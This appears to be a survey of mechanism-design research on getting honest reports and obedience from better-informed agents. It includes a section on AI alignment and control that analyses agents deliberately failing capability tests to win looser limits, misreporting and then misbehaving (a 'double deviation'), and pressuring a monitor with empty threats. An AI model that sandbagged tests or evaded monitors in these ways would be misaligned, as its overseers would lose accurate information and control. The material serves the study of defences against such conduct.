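Without advice, the investor picks the second asset. If the broker mentions the exchange rate, an investor who is free to choose will pick the second contract in the table, which costs the broker 1. So the broker says nothing, although the third contract would be better for both of them.

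Under iterated revelation, the investor first commits to the best contract they can describe, which is always to hold the second asset. If the broker then reveals something new, the investor proposes another contract, which replaces the first only if the broker agrees. They repeat this until the broker rejects a proposal or has nothing new to reveal. Because the broker can insist on the old contract, the investor has to offer the broker at least 2. Of the contracts that do so, the third is best for the investor, and both gain from the broker's disclosure.

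The broker can gain more by revealing information gradually. Suppose the investor has not heard of the second asset either, and so starts with the first, which gives the investor 2 and the broker nothing. If the broker reveals everything at once, the investor proposes the contract that gives the investor 5 and the broker 1. If the broker mentions only the second asset and waits for the investor to adopt it, the broker's minimum rises to 2. Mentioning the exchange rate then leads to payoffs of 4 for the investor and 3 for the broker. Because of their initial ignorance, the investor gets 1 less than if the broker had revealed everything at once, even though the broker still reveals everything in the end.

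Piermont proves that some version of this procedure can achieve any result a designer could achieve through voluntary disclosure. In each round, a cautious designer should propose the contract that is best for them at that point, among those the expert would accept, and doesn't need to guess what the expert is holding back. Later rounds can't make the designer worse off, so the worst case is that the expert has nothing more to add.

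The procedure depends on the designer's promise not to replace a contract without the expert's consent. Piermont doubts that a politician drafting a law could credibly give a scientific adviser such a veto. Without that commitment, no mechanism can ensure that the expert reveals everything.

### When silence pays more

Both mechanisms ensure that the agent doesn't lose by speaking, so the designer must know what silence is worth to it. Pram and Schipper's bonus covers only what an agent could gain from silence within the mechanism. Suppose the first bidder plans to buy three more farms with similar barns, and expects to gain 1 on each as long as nobody else thinks of film companies. Silence is now worth 4 to him and speaking is worth 1, so he says nothing. A larger bonus would solve this, but to set it the designer would have to know about his plans, which depend on the idea he is hiding.

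Piermont's designer must know how much the expert gains from each contract. Suppose the broker secretly earns an extra 3 whenever the investor holds the second asset. Always holding it is then worth 5 to the broker, while the third contract in the table is worth only 4.5, so the broker will reject that contract or never mention the exchange rate. The investor still gets 3 and is no better or worse off for using the procedure.

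Requiring the broker's agreement to change the contract can do harm if a disclosure changes what the existing contract is worth. Piermont's model excludes this possibility. If the broker revealed that the second asset was about to collapse, the investor would still have to hold it until the broker agreed to a change.

Pram and Schipper's mechanism faces a different problem when agents suspect that others know more than they do. If learning about the barn had raised the second bidder's value only to 1.5, she would have lost the auction and still owed the bonus of 1. An agent that foresees such charges may refuse to take part. In a version for procurement, the buyer pays the bonus, which removes this risk for the sellers. An agent may also miss a bonus it was counting on. In the contractors' example, each has thought of something the other has missed, so neither gets a bonus because neither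 was the first to mention the whole list.

Piermont concludes that when knowledge is divided this way and money is unavailable, no rule can always get both sides to reveal everything they know and then use it efficiently. Suppose the designer knows a plan that gives the designer 1 and the expert 2, the expert knows one that gives the designer 2 and the expert 1, and otherwise both get nothing. Each would rather use the other's plan. If the rule picks the designer's plan when both are known, the designer will hide it, and if it picks the expert's, the expert will. Pram and Schipper avoid this result because their agents can pay one another.

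Neither mechanism covers tricks that the agent means to use itself. In both models the rules carry out the final choice, so the agent has no further decisions to make. But a contractor who has won a job still has to do the work, and may know ways of cutting corners that they never mentioned. The designer has to rely on a contract like Carroll's to guard against these, and on a measure of output that would show the damage.

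## Can a weaker party get honesty from a stronger agent by reward alone?

Carroll's contract protects a designer who can see the agent's output. But designers often want an answer from a more capable agent, such as the chance that a dam will hold, and can't tell a good answer from a bad one. Economists and computer scientists have found payment rules that still make telling the truth the agent's best choice. The simplest rules are designed for an agent that cares only about the payment, and it is harder to design rules for an agent that has other aims.

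### Paying for a forecast

A designer asks an agent for the probability of rain tomorrow, and the agent reports r. Let x be 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. The *quadratic score* pays

1 − (r − x)².

If the agent believes that the probability is p, its expected pay works out as

1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)².

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is smallest when r equals p. An agent that believes the probability is 0.8 expects a reward of 0.84 from reporting 0.8, 0.80 from reporting 1, and 0.75 from reporting 0.5.

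Some sensible-looking payment rules encourage dishonesty. If the designer paid r when it rained and 1 − r when it didn't, the same agent would expect 0.68 from reporting honestly and 0.80 from claiming certainty, so it would exaggerate.

A scoring rule is *proper* if an honest report always gets the best expected score, and *strictly proper* if no other report does as well. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the idea to weather forecasting. Brier proposed the quadratic score in 1950 because he wanted one that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". John McCarthy stated the general condition in 1956.

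A graph of an honest agent's expected reward against its belief p shows why such rules work. For the quadratic score, the graph is a U-shaped curve with a height of 1 at either end and 0.75 in the middle. Any particular report r earns one reward if it rains and another if it doesn't, so its expected reward is a straight line in p, which touches the curve at p = r. Because the curve bends upwards, the line lies below it everywhere else, so an agent with any other belief expects less from reporting r than from reporting honestly. The statistician Leonard Savage showed in 1971 that when there are finitely many outcomes, every proper rule comes from a curve like this.

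The designer doesn't need to know how to forecast, but must be able to check whether it rained. The shape of the curve also means a better-informed agent earns more on average. If some research would move an agent's belief from 0.5 to either 0.8 or 0.2, its expected pay would rise from 0.75 to 0.84, so it would do the research if that cost less than 0.09.

*Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) examines which rule gives the agent the strongest incentive to do such research when every payment must lie between 0 and 1. For an agent that starts with a probability of 0.5 and is indifferent to risk, the best rule pays 1 if the outcome the agent called more likely happens and nothing otherwise. The research is then worth 0.3 to the agent instead of 0.09. But this rule pays the same for every report above 0.5, so the agent has no reason to say 0.8 rather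 than 0.6. A designer who wants exact probabilities has to use a rule that gives a weaker incentive to do the research.

### Risk, outside interests and self-fulfilling forecasts

An honest report of 0.8 pays 0.96 if it rains but only 0.36 if it doesn't, while a report of 0.5 pays 0.75 either way. As Liu and Saona point out, an agent that dislikes risk enough will report 0.5. A known remedy is to pay in chances of winning a fixed prize. The honest report then gives the agent an 84 per cent chance of the prize, and the report of 0.5 gives it a 75 per cent chance. Any agent that maximises expected utility prefers the higher chance, however it feels about risking money.

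Outside interests are harder to deal with. Suppose the agent also sells umbrellas, and gains 0.1 × r in sales when it reports r. Its best report is now 0.85. If the designer makes the score ten times larger, the best report falls to 0.805, which is closer to the truth but still too high.

A stake that depends on a threshold distorts the forecast more. If the city cancels a concert whenever the forecast reaches 0.9, and the agent gains 0.02 from the cancellation, an agent whose true estimate is 0.8 will report 0.9, because the lie lowers its score by only 0.01. The penalty is the square of the lie's size, so a small lie lowers the score very little. To know how large to make the score, the designer has to know roughly how much the agent could gain outside it.

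The score can also fail when the forecast affects the event. Suppose an agent publishes the probability r that a bank will fail, and customers who read it withdraw their money, which changes the true probability to 0.1 + 0.8r.

| Published forecast | True probability of failure | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.90 |

Only the forecast of 0.5 turns out to be accurate, and it earns the agent less than any other. The score rewards predictability, and the agent can make the bank's fate more predictable by calming the customers or frightening them. The agent is indifferent between the two. A designer could avoid this by keeping a random few forecasts secret and scoring only those, because a forecast that nobody reads can't affect the event. The agent would then report what it expects to happen if nobody sees its forecast, which may not be what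 the designer most wants to know.

### Rational proofs

Scoring rules reward beliefs about uncertain events. *Rational Proofs* (Azar and Micali, 2012) uses them for questions that have a definite answer the designer cannot compute. The agent, Merlin, has unlimited computing power and wants money, while the judge, Arthur, can only do quick calculations and toss coins.

Arthur has a logical formula with n variables, each true or false, and wants to know how many of the 2ⁿ possible settings make it true. He can easily check one setting, but with 100 variables there are about 10³⁰. The protocol has a single round.

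1. Merlin states a count, y.
2. Arthur sets each variable by tossing a coin and checks whether the formula comes out true.
3. Arthur treats y/2ⁿ as a forecast that it would, and pays Merlin by the quadratic score.

If 700 of 1,024 settings make a formula true, a random setting makes it true with probability 700/1,024. Reporting a count of 700 is therefore the honest forecast, and reporting any other count lowers Merlin's expected reward.

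Arthur never verifies the count, since the one setting he checks tells him almost nothing about it. He believes Merlin only because a false count would have lowered Merlin's expected reward. In an ordinary interactive proof, by contrast, the prover has to convince a judge who suspects it of cheating, which can take many more rounds.

The drawback is that a small miscount loses Merlin very little. If the top payment is 1, miscounting by one setting costs him 1/4ⁿ on average, where n is the number of variables. With 10 variables, that is about a millionth. With 100 variables, Arthur would have to offer a prize of more than 10⁵⁸ pounds to make the same error cost a penny.

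Arthur can pay much less for an approximate answer. An agent that comes within e of its highest expected pay can misstate the fraction of true settings by at most the square root of e. If Merlin ignores differences in pay smaller than 0.0001, Arthur still learns the fraction to within one percentage point. That is precise enough to tell whether most settings are true when the fraction is 68 per cent, but not when it is 50.1 per cent.

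In later papers, the size of this gap is a design goal. *Structural Complexity of Rational Interactive Proofs* (2023) defines a lower bound on the difference between the expected rewards of the prover's best and second-best messages. *Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees* (2018) studies protocols that guarantee a gap while keeping the judge's budget constant.

In longer protocols, Arthur may need Merlin's answer to one hard question before he can pose the next, and Merlin might give up some pay on the first answer to earn more on later ones. Azar and Micali prevent this by multiplying the reward by a further Δ/(1 + Δ) at each round, where Δ is the smallest possible loss from a lie. All the later rewards together then add up to no more than Δ. If Δ is 0.01, Merlin earns about 1 per cent as much for the second answer as for the first, and about 0.01 per cent as much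 for the third. Δ is already tiny in the counting problem, so the later payments almost vanish.

If Merlin can't do the count, his best reply is the average of the fractions he thinks possible, and Arthur can't tell from the reply that it is an estimate. Azar and Micali leave open whether a judge can distinguish an expert with unlimited computing power from one without it.

### Ability can be hidden but not faked

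Azar and Micali assume that Merlin wants money and can compute anything. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) drops both assumptions. It is about AI agents, whose aims and abilities emerge from training, but the theory applies to any agent that knows more about itself than the designer does.

In their model, there is an unknown state of the world, such as which illness a patient has, and the agent must choose an action to suit it. An agent's type t has four parts:

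- A[t], the set of actions it can take
- u[t], the utility it gets from each action in each state
- h[t], its beliefs about the state
- π[t], the quality of the signal about the state that it will receive before it acts

The second part represents the agent's aims, and the first and last represent its abilities. The designer announces rewards that depend on what the agent reports and does, and can forbid an action by giving it a reward of minus infinity. Unlike Carroll's designer, this one doesn't mind how much reward it gives, since a reward in training need not cost money.

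A report here includes any behaviour that the designer can observe before deciding what to allow, such as the result of a test. In a lifting test, an agent that can lift 100 kilograms can imitate one that can lift only 50, but not the other way round. Bergemann and colleagues write t ⊵ t′ when type t can pass every test that type t′ can. An agent of type t can then pass itself off as t′, even if t′ cannot pass for t.

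*Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design* (Green and Laffont, 1986) introduced models in which an agent's true type limits what it can report. *Hard Evidence and Mechanism Design* (Bull and Watson, 2002) illustrates a one-sided limit of this kind with an archaeologist who may have found a rare coin. He can show or hide the coin if he has it, but he can't show one he doesn't have.

Limits on lying can break the revelation principle, which lets a designer consider only rules that make honesty optimal. *Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information* (Strausz, 2017) retells an example from Green and Laffont with three types. We can picture the types as novices, trainees and experts who all want a licence. A novice can pass for a trainee and a trainee can pass for an expert, but a novice can't pass for an expert. The designer wants to license the trainees and the experts.

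The weaker party can license experts and trainees but not novices by licensing everyone who claims to be an expert. Trainees will lie to get a licence, but novices can't make that claim. No rule under which everyone tells the truth can achieve this, because it would have to license people who claim to be trainees, and novices would then claim to be trainees.

*Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (2021) proves that when the principle fails in this way, finding the best rule is *NP-hard*, even if there are only two outcomes and all types want the same one. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check.

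Bergemann and colleagues avoid the difficulty by assuming that imitation is transitive. If a novice can pass for a trainee and a trainee can pass for an expert, a novice can pass for an expert. Imitation is transitive whenever agents can withhold certificates but cannot forge them. Bull and Watson argue that a closely related condition is common in practice, because it holds whenever people can present any combination of the documents they have. With transitivity, the revelation principle holds again, and *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) states a version for agents that report and act over several periods.

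### Why honesty and obedience go together

An auctioneer needs only honest bids, because the rules then determine the sale. Here the agent acts after it reports, so the designer needs it both to report honestly and to follow the recommendation it gets. The designer has to check these two requirements together.

Suppose a firm asks its new accountant whether he has gambling debts, and will assign him to filing if he says yes and to the cash desk if he says no. Here is what each option is worth to an accountant who has debts.

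| | Does the job properly | Doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Admits the debts | 5 | 4 |
| Denies them | 3 | 8 |

Honest obedience is worth 5 to him. If the firm assumes that he will do whatever job it gives him, he has no reason to lie, because lying would get him only 3. If it assumes that he has told the truth, he has no reason to neglect the job, because that would get him only 4. But he can deny the debts and then rob the till, which is worth 8. Bergemann and colleagues call this a *double deviation*, and their definition of incentive compatibility rules it out by comparing honest obedience with every combination of a false report and a later action.

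The comparison also has to allow for what the agent learns after reporting. An agent that is content to cooperate in ordinary circumstances may change its mind when it discovers a chance to gain much more by cheating.

### The two cycle conditions

Bergemann and colleagues show which behaviour rewards can produce when the rewards depend on the report and the action but not on the state, which the designer may never observe. They assume finitely many types and give one condition for obedience and one for honesty.

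For obedience, take a single type t. Let a(s) be the action that the designer wants after signal s, and let Uₜ(a, s) be what action a is worth to the agent after that signal, before any reward. For every cycle of signals s₁, s₂, …, sₖ that returns to s₁, the sum round the cycle must satisfy

Σ [Uₜ(a(sᵢ), sᵢ) − Uₜ(a(sᵢ₊₁), sᵢ)] ≥ 0.  (O)

In words, the agent must not gain in total by taking, after each signal, the action meant for the next signal in the cycle. The rewards don't appear because they cancel, since each action occurs once as the one the agent should take and once as the one it might take instead.

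For example, suppose an agent controls a building's temperature, and its rewards can depend on whether it heats or cools but not on the weather. The designer wants heating on cold days and cooling on hot ones. If the agent values heating by 3 more than cooling every day, the sum is 3 − 3 = 0, so the condition holds, and a reward of 3 for cooling makes the agent willing to obey. If it instead values cooling by 3 more on cold days and heating by 3 more on hot ones, the sum is −6 and the condition fails. The reward for heating would have to be at least 3 larger than the reward for cooling to get heating on cold days, and at least 3 smaller to get cooling on hot days, which is impossible. Rewards like these can correct a constant preference for one action, but not preferences that are the opposite of the designer's in every state.

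For honesty, let G(t, t′) be what type t expects if it claims to be t′ and then does whatever suits it best under the rewards for t′, leaving aside any fixed bonus for the claim itself. For every cycle of types in which each can pass for the next, the designer must be able to choose the rewards for actions so that

Σ [G(tᵢ, tᵢ) − G(tᵢ, tᵢ₊₁)] ≥ 0.  (T)

If each type in a cycle claims to be the next, their total gain must not be positive. This condition covers the accountant's trick because G allows the agent to choose any action after a false report. Fixed bonuses cancel when the gains are added around the cycle, as the rewards for actions do in (O).

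Hidden ability is an easier problem than hidden aims. Imitation is transitive, so any type in a cycle can imitate every other type in it, and a stronger type never shares a cycle with one that can't imitate it. The designer can offer a large reward for passing a test that weaker agents can't pass. If rewards are free and unlimited, as the model assumes, an agent that hides only its ability will reveal it for a large enough reward. Agents with the same abilities but different aims can all imitate one another, and condition (T) limits what the designer can get from them.

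### Capping a biased agent

Designers often can't fine-tune an agent's rewards and can only decide what the agent may do. Bergemann and colleagues study this in a model where the state is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. Only the agent sees the state. The designer wants the action to equal the state and loses the square of any difference. The agent wants the action to exceed the state by a fixed amount b, called its *bias*. For example, the agent might be a purchasing program whose objective always favors ordering somewhat more stock than the shop needs.

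With a bias of 0.25, an unrestricted agent always overshoots by 0.25, and the designer loses 0.0625. The designer can reduce the expected loss to about 0.042 by capping the action at 0.75. This cap binds whenever the state is above 0.5, and it is the best cap because it equals the average of the states in which it binds. The agent still overshoots by 0.25 when the state is below 0.5, but above 0.5 it chooses 0.75, which can be too high or too low by at most 0.25.

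| Bias | Best cap | Expected loss without a cap | Expected loss with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.063 | 0.042 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.160 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The best cap is 1 − b for any bias b up to one half. In the last row the agent is useless, since the designer could get the same loss of 0.083 by always choosing 0.5.

Now suppose agents differ in ability, meaning the highest action they can take. The designer doesn't know an agent's ability but can test it, and knows how biased an agent of each ability would be. A stronger agent can score low on purpose to get whatever cap follows a low score, so the cap can't fall as the score rises. Suppose the agent is equally likely to have an ability of 0.8 or 1.

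| Bias as ability rises | Best cap for the weaker agent | Best cap for the stronger agent | Can a test deliver both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls from 0.3 to 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | Yes |
| Rises from 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 | No |

In the first row, the stronger agent gets the looser cap by doing its best on a test that the weaker agent can't pass. Bergemann and colleagues prove that whenever more able agents are less biased, testing gives the designer the same result as knowing each agent's ability and bias.

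In the second row, the stronger agent prefers the weaker one's cap and would deliberately fail the test to get it, so the designer does best by setting the same cap for both, at about 0.78. Bergemann and colleagues prove that whenever bias rises with ability, testing cannot improve on the best common cap. Testing is therefore useless when the strongest agents are the least trustworthy, which is when it would matter most.

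A common cap can do almost as well as full information. In the example, the designer's expected loss is 0.041 with no cap, 0.033 with the common cap and 0.032 with full information. If bias rises over some abilities and falls over others, the best scheme gives one cap to agents in a middle range of ability and looser caps to agents that prove they are beyond it.

These results depend heavily on the designer knowing how bias varies with ability. A designer who wrongly believes that stronger agents are less biased will loosen the cap for the agents that most need a tight one, and the test scores won't reveal the mistake.

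Asking an agent about its bias doesn't help either, if the designer can only permit or forbid actions. Suppose every agent can take any action, and its bias is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3. Bergemann and colleagues show that no menu of permissions does better than a single cap, which here is again about 0.78. The designer wants to give the more biased agent less freedom, but that agent always claims whichever bias gets it more.

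Rewards are more powerful than permissions when the designer knows the bias. Charging the agent 2b for each unit of action exactly cancels a bias of b, so an agent with a bias of 0.25 would match the state if each unit cost it 0.5. But the designer can't use rewards to get the agent to reveal its bias. If the bias could be either 0.1 or 0.3, the sum in condition (T) is about −0.07. A bonus large enough to make the more biased type accept the higher charge would also attract the less biased type, which takes lower actions and so loses less to the charge. No rewards based only on reports and actions can make both types match the state.

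### A weak monitor

The designer may get the missing information from a third party. In another model, Bergemann and colleagues add a *monitor* that can't do the task or see the state but can see the strong agent's bias exactly. The monitor has its own bias: it wants the action to exceed the state by w.

Giving the monitor more power isn't always an improvement. With w at 0.1, the designer's expected loss depends on what the monitor may do.

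| What the monitor controls | Loss if the strong agent is unbiased | Loss if its bias is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to let the agent act or impose an action of 0.5 | 0 | 0.090 |
| Which actions the agent may take | 0.003 | 0.063 |
| The agent's rewards | 0.010 | 0.010 |

A monitor that controls the rewards replaces the strong agent's bias with the monitor's own. This is worthwhile only if the agent is badly biased. With these figures, simple approval is best if the agent's chance of being biased is below about 9 per cent, and control of rewards is best if it is above about 12 per cent.

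The designer can do better than all three by letting the monitor choose only from a list of reward schedules, one for each bias the strong agent might have, so that choosing a schedule amounts to naming a bias.

1. The monitor names a figure for the strong agent's bias.
2. The agent pays twice that figure for each unit of action between 0 and 1. If the figure is right, this cancels its bias.
3. The agent may also take either of two extreme actions, such as 1.6 and −0.6. The designer sets the rewards for these so that they tempt the agent only if the monitor's figure was wrong.

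Suppose the agent's true bias is 0.3. The monitor would like to name a bias of 0.2, so that the agent would overshoot the state by 0.1, as the monitor wants. But under that schedule the agent would jump to 1.6 whenever the state was above 0.9. The monitor's expected loss would then be 0.03, compared with 0.01 if it names 0.3, so it names 0.3 and the agent matches the state.

Bergemann and colleagues prove that this works for any bias the monitor might have, as long as the designer knows an upper limit on its size and makes the extreme actions extreme enough. The designer doesn't need to know either party's bias and has no loss.

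The arrangement works perfectly only if the designer can observe the agent's actions exactly, reward them without limit, and tolerate leaving the extreme actions available. The monitor's diagnosis must also be perfect. If it were off by 0.05, equally often in either direction, and the monitor reported it unchanged, the agent would take an extreme action one time in twenty. The designer would then lose about 0.022 on average, compared with about 0.013 under a cruder arrangement in which the monitor made the same errors but controlled the rewards freely.

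The proof also assumes that the strong agent does what is best for it under whichever schedule it faces. If so, the monitor and the agent each have a single best choice. But suppose the agent could convince the monitor that it would take the extreme action whenever the monitor named its true bias. The monitor might then name a smaller figure, and the agent would never have to carry out the threat. This is also a Nash equilibrium, but it depends on an empty threat.

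### Scoring agents against one another

If nobody can see the state or the agents' biases, a designer with several agents can score each one's report as a forecast of the others' reports. Bergemann and colleagues show that if each type holds different beliefs about the other agents, a large enough score outweighs anything an agent could gain by lying, so the designer can get any behaviour the agents are capable of. The designer has to know exactly what each type believes, as with Crémer and McLean's side bets.

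Their example can be retold with two gatekeepers, one at each end of a bridge. Half the time the bridge is safe, and both keepers see a green light. When it is unsafe, one sees red and the other sees green. The designer wants both gates open if both lights are green and both shut otherwise, but each keeper always prefers to open their gate. A keeper who sees green thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the other light is also green, and a keeper who sees red is sure that the other is green. The quadratic score turns these beliefs into payments.

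| Keeper's report | Other keeper reports green | Other keeper reports red |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| Red | 1 | −1 |

If the other keeper is honest, a keeper who sees green expects 5/9 from telling the truth and 1/3 from lying. A keeper who sees red expects 1 from telling the truth and 7/9 from lying, so honesty is better by 2/9 in both cases. A further payment cancels the keepers' wish to open the gates, and the designer forbids any action other than the one the reports call for.

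Bergemann and colleagues require only that the designer's preferred outcome be one equilibrium, and leave ruling out others to future work. This example has at least one other equilibrium, in which the first keeper always reports green and the second always reports red. The first gets 1/9 and would get −1 by switching, and the second gets 1 and would get 7/9, so neither gains by changing its report, whatever its own light shows. In this equilibrium, the gates stay shut even when the bridge is safe.

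## When do agents depart from the predicted equilibrium?

In the bridge example, a designer who predicted honest reports could be wrong even though both keepers choose as well as they can. To predict a particular Nash equilibrium, a forecaster must assume both that each agent chooses well and that each is right about what the others will do.

### What the agents have to know

Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, give sufficient conditions for agents' choices to form a Nash equilibrium. In the simplest case, each agent is rational, knows its own payoffs and knows what the others will choose, so each choice is a best reply to the rest. The agents don't need to know that the others are rational.

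An agent can usually only assign probabilities to what the others will do. Aumann and Brandenburger show that two agents' expectations still form an equilibrium if each knows both sets of payoffs, knows that the other is rational, and knows what the other expects. Suppose one agent, Colin, thinks the other, Rowena, might go left. He knows her payoffs, that she is rational, and what she expects of him, so going left must be a best reply to that expectation. The same reasoning applies to whatever she thinks he might do.

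With three agents, two of them may expect different things of the third. Aumann and Brandenburger then also require that the agents' beliefs come from a common prior and that their expectations are common knowledge. Agents can still reach an equilibrium by luck without any of these conditions.

Greater ability helps with only some of these conditions. A more capable agent may reason without error and know more about everyone's payoffs, but it can't work out from that alone what the others expect. People usually learn this from a law, a habit or a conversation.

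If the agents' rationality and payoffs are common knowledge but nobody knows what anyone expects, the forecaster can rule out only the choices that are not *rationalizable*, a concept that Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce introduced in 1984. To find the rationalizable choices, the forecaster first deletes every choice that is not a best reply to any belief about what the others will do. The forecaster then deletes every choice that was a best reply only to deleted choices, and repeats this step until no more can be deleted.

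When two cars meet on a narrow road, this procedure deletes neither option, because keeping left and keeping right are each the best reply to a driver who does the same. If one driver expects the other to keep left, and the other expects the first to keep right, they crash, even though each made the best choice given what they expected.

### How many steps ahead?

In other games, a similar procedure leaves a single answer that hardly anyone gives. In the guessing game, each player names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins a prize. The average can't exceed 100, so a guess above 66.7 is never better than 66.7 and is sometimes worse. If nobody guesses above 66.7, the same is true of guesses above 44.4. After ten rounds of this, the highest sensible guess is 1.7, and the only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to guess 0.

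In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) had four groups of 15 to 18 people play this version for a prize of about $13. Nobody guessed 0 in the first round. The average was 36.7, so the best guess was about 24.5. A player who guessed the equilibrium of 0 would have lost to one who guessed 25.

Nagel explained the guesses by how many steps the players reasoned. Someone who expects the others to average 50 guesses 33, and someone who expects everyone else to reason that way guesses 22. About half the guesses were close to one of these two numbers, and at most a tenth showed three or more steps. The guesses fell over four rounds, but the players mostly still took two steps, starting from the last round's average instead of from 50.

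In what economists call *level-k* reasoning, a level-0 player acts on instinct, a level-1 player gives the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player gives the best reply to level 1, and so on. A player who can reason further should not always do so, because the best choice depends on how far the others will reason. To forecast a very capable player's choice, we therefore need to know how far that player expects its opponents to reason.

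Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025), in *Strategizing with AI*, gave the game to five language models, including ChatGPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, according to HSE University. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, reports that the models guessed about 18, compared with 37 for people. The models' guess is closer to the equilibrium, but it would have been too low in Nagel's groups.

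Teo also had models from the Qwen 2.5 family play a game in which four players can put tokens into a shared pot over ten rounds. Each token in the pot returns 0.4 to every player, so keeping all one's tokens is the dominant strategy. People typically start by giving about half and then give less. The models' contributions stayed level or rose, even when the models were told which round was last. But Teo cites Affonso's larger comparison of 25 models, in which cooperation did collapse in the last round. The Qwen models were small by current standards, so the result is weak evidence about today's best systems.

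### Can a designer exploit shallow reasoning?

Limited reasoning is a problem for mechanisms with many steps, such as Abreu and Matsushima's mechanism with its hundred small reports. But a designer might also be able to exploit it, by getting agents who think only one step ahead to produce outcomes that no equilibrium allows.

*Level-k Mechanism Design* (De Clippel, Saran and Serrano, 2016) discusses an example from Vincent Crawford. A buyer's value for an item and a seller's cost are each equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The buyer names a bid and the seller names an ask. If the bid is at least as high as the ask, they trade at the midpoint.

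Suppose each trader assumes that the other will name a number at random. The buyer's best bid is then two-thirds of the item's value, and the seller's best ask is one-third plus two-thirds of the cost. A buyer with a value of 0.5 bids 0.33 and almost never trades, because no seller asks for less than that. If this buyer bid 0.5, as a buyer with a value of 0.75 does, they would trade a quarter of the time and gain about 0.04 on each trade. They bid too low because they have misjudged the sellers. Buyers who knew how sellers behaved would change their bids, so no mechanism could produce this pattern of trade in equilibrium.

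But the designer has to be sure that both traders are at level 1. De Clippel and colleagues consider a designer who can't rule out either level 1 or level 2, and who wants the outcome to depend only on the agents' types, whatever their levels. They prove that the desired rule must then be incentive compatible in the ordinary sense, as it must be for agents in equilibrium.

The proof uses the fact that a level-2 agent gives the best reply to level-1 agents. Since the mechanism works at both levels, the agent gets the outcome meant for its type by acting as that type does, and would get another type's outcome by acting as that other type does. It prefers the outcome meant for its own type, so it would also not gain by lying to a designer who asked for its type directly. Conversely, if honesty is strictly better than any lie that changes the outcome, asking for types directly works at every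 level, provided that agents start by expecting others to be honest.

A designer who relies on agents' level of reasoning can lose badly when that level changes. Crawford and co-authors constructed an auction that can raise as much revenue as the seller likes when both bidders reason an odd number of steps, but raises nothing otherwise. If each bidder then reasoned one step further, the seller's revenue would fall to zero.

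*Mechanism design with level-k types* reaches the more hopeful result that a mechanism for the same kind of trade can always get the item to whoever values it more. A classic theorem by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite shows that this is impossible in equilibrium when trade is voluntary and unsubsidised. The level-k result may be compatible with that of de Clippel and colleagues, because they hold the whole outcome fixed, including the price, while efficient trade settles only who gets the item.

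### Beliefs the forecaster cannot see

Reasoning further ahead can make agents harder to predict, because their choices then depend on more remote beliefs. Ariel Rubinstein showed this in 1989 with an example of two players communicating by e-mail. *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* (Weinstein and Yildiz, 2007) uses a version of the example that we can picture with two generals.

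If conditions are good and both generals attack, each gains 0.4. A general who attacks alone loses 0.6, and one who holds back gets 0. When it is common knowledge that conditions are good, both attacking is an equilibrium, and so is both holding back.

Now suppose there is an even chance that conditions are bad, in which case attacking is always worse than holding back. Only the first general can see the conditions. If they are good, the first general's computer sends a message, and each computer automatically answers every message it receives. Half of all messages get lost, and the exchange stops at the first loss.

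1. A first general who sees bad conditions holds back.
2. A second general who has received nothing thinks there is a two-thirds chance that conditions are bad, and so holds back too.
3. A first general who sees good conditions but gets no answer thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the message was lost. The second general would then hold back, so attacking would yield at most ⅓ × 0.4 − ⅔ × 0.6, or about −0.27. The first general holds back.
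4. The same calculation applies to whichever general is waiting for an answer, however many messages have arrived.

So neither general ever attacks. But if conditions are either good or excellent, and even a lone attacker gains when they are excellent, similar reasoning leads both generals to always attack. A general waiting for an answer now thinks there is at least a two-thirds chance that the other will attack, so the expected payoff from attacking is at least ⅔ × 0.4 − ⅓ × 0.6, or about 0.07.

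After twenty messages, each general in both versions knows that conditions are good, knows that the other knows, and so on through many levels. The two versions differ only in beliefs about beliefs that are too many levels up for a forecaster to ask about, yet the generals in one version do the opposite of those in the other.

Weinstein and Yildiz prove that this is general. In a model with finitely many types, a very slight change in an agent's beliefs can make any one of its rationalizable actions the only rationalizable one, and that action stays the only one under any further change that is small enough. If a forecaster uses a theory that picks out one equilibrium, such as the one that is best for everybody, the prediction holds despite every small error about beliefs only if it was already true of all the rationalizable actions.

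The theorem relies on two conditions. The first is that, for every action, the agents can conceive of circumstances in which that action is strictly dominant, so in effect nothing about the payoffs is common knowledge. Penta (2013) argues that this is unnecessarily demanding in many settings. For example, if everyone knows that no sane general would attack alone, the second version of the story cannot start.

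The second condition concerns what counts as a small change. Weinstein and Yildiz treat two sets of beliefs as close if they nearly agree through many levels, even if they differ completely beyond that. In the story, the generals started with an even chance that conditions were something other than merely good. Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris also required the starting probabilities to be close. Under their test, a nearby model can make holding back the only outcome in this game, but no nearby model can do the same for attacking.

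Someone who thinks only two steps ahead doesn't reason far enough to reach the remote beliefs that produce the result, and might attack in both versions after twenty messages. De Clippel, Saran and Serrano (2021), in *Continuous Level-k Mechanism Design*, find a similar contrast for designers. If a mechanism has to keep working when the designer's model is slightly wrong, the requirements become severe when agents play the equilibrium but hardly change when agents have limited depth of reasoning.

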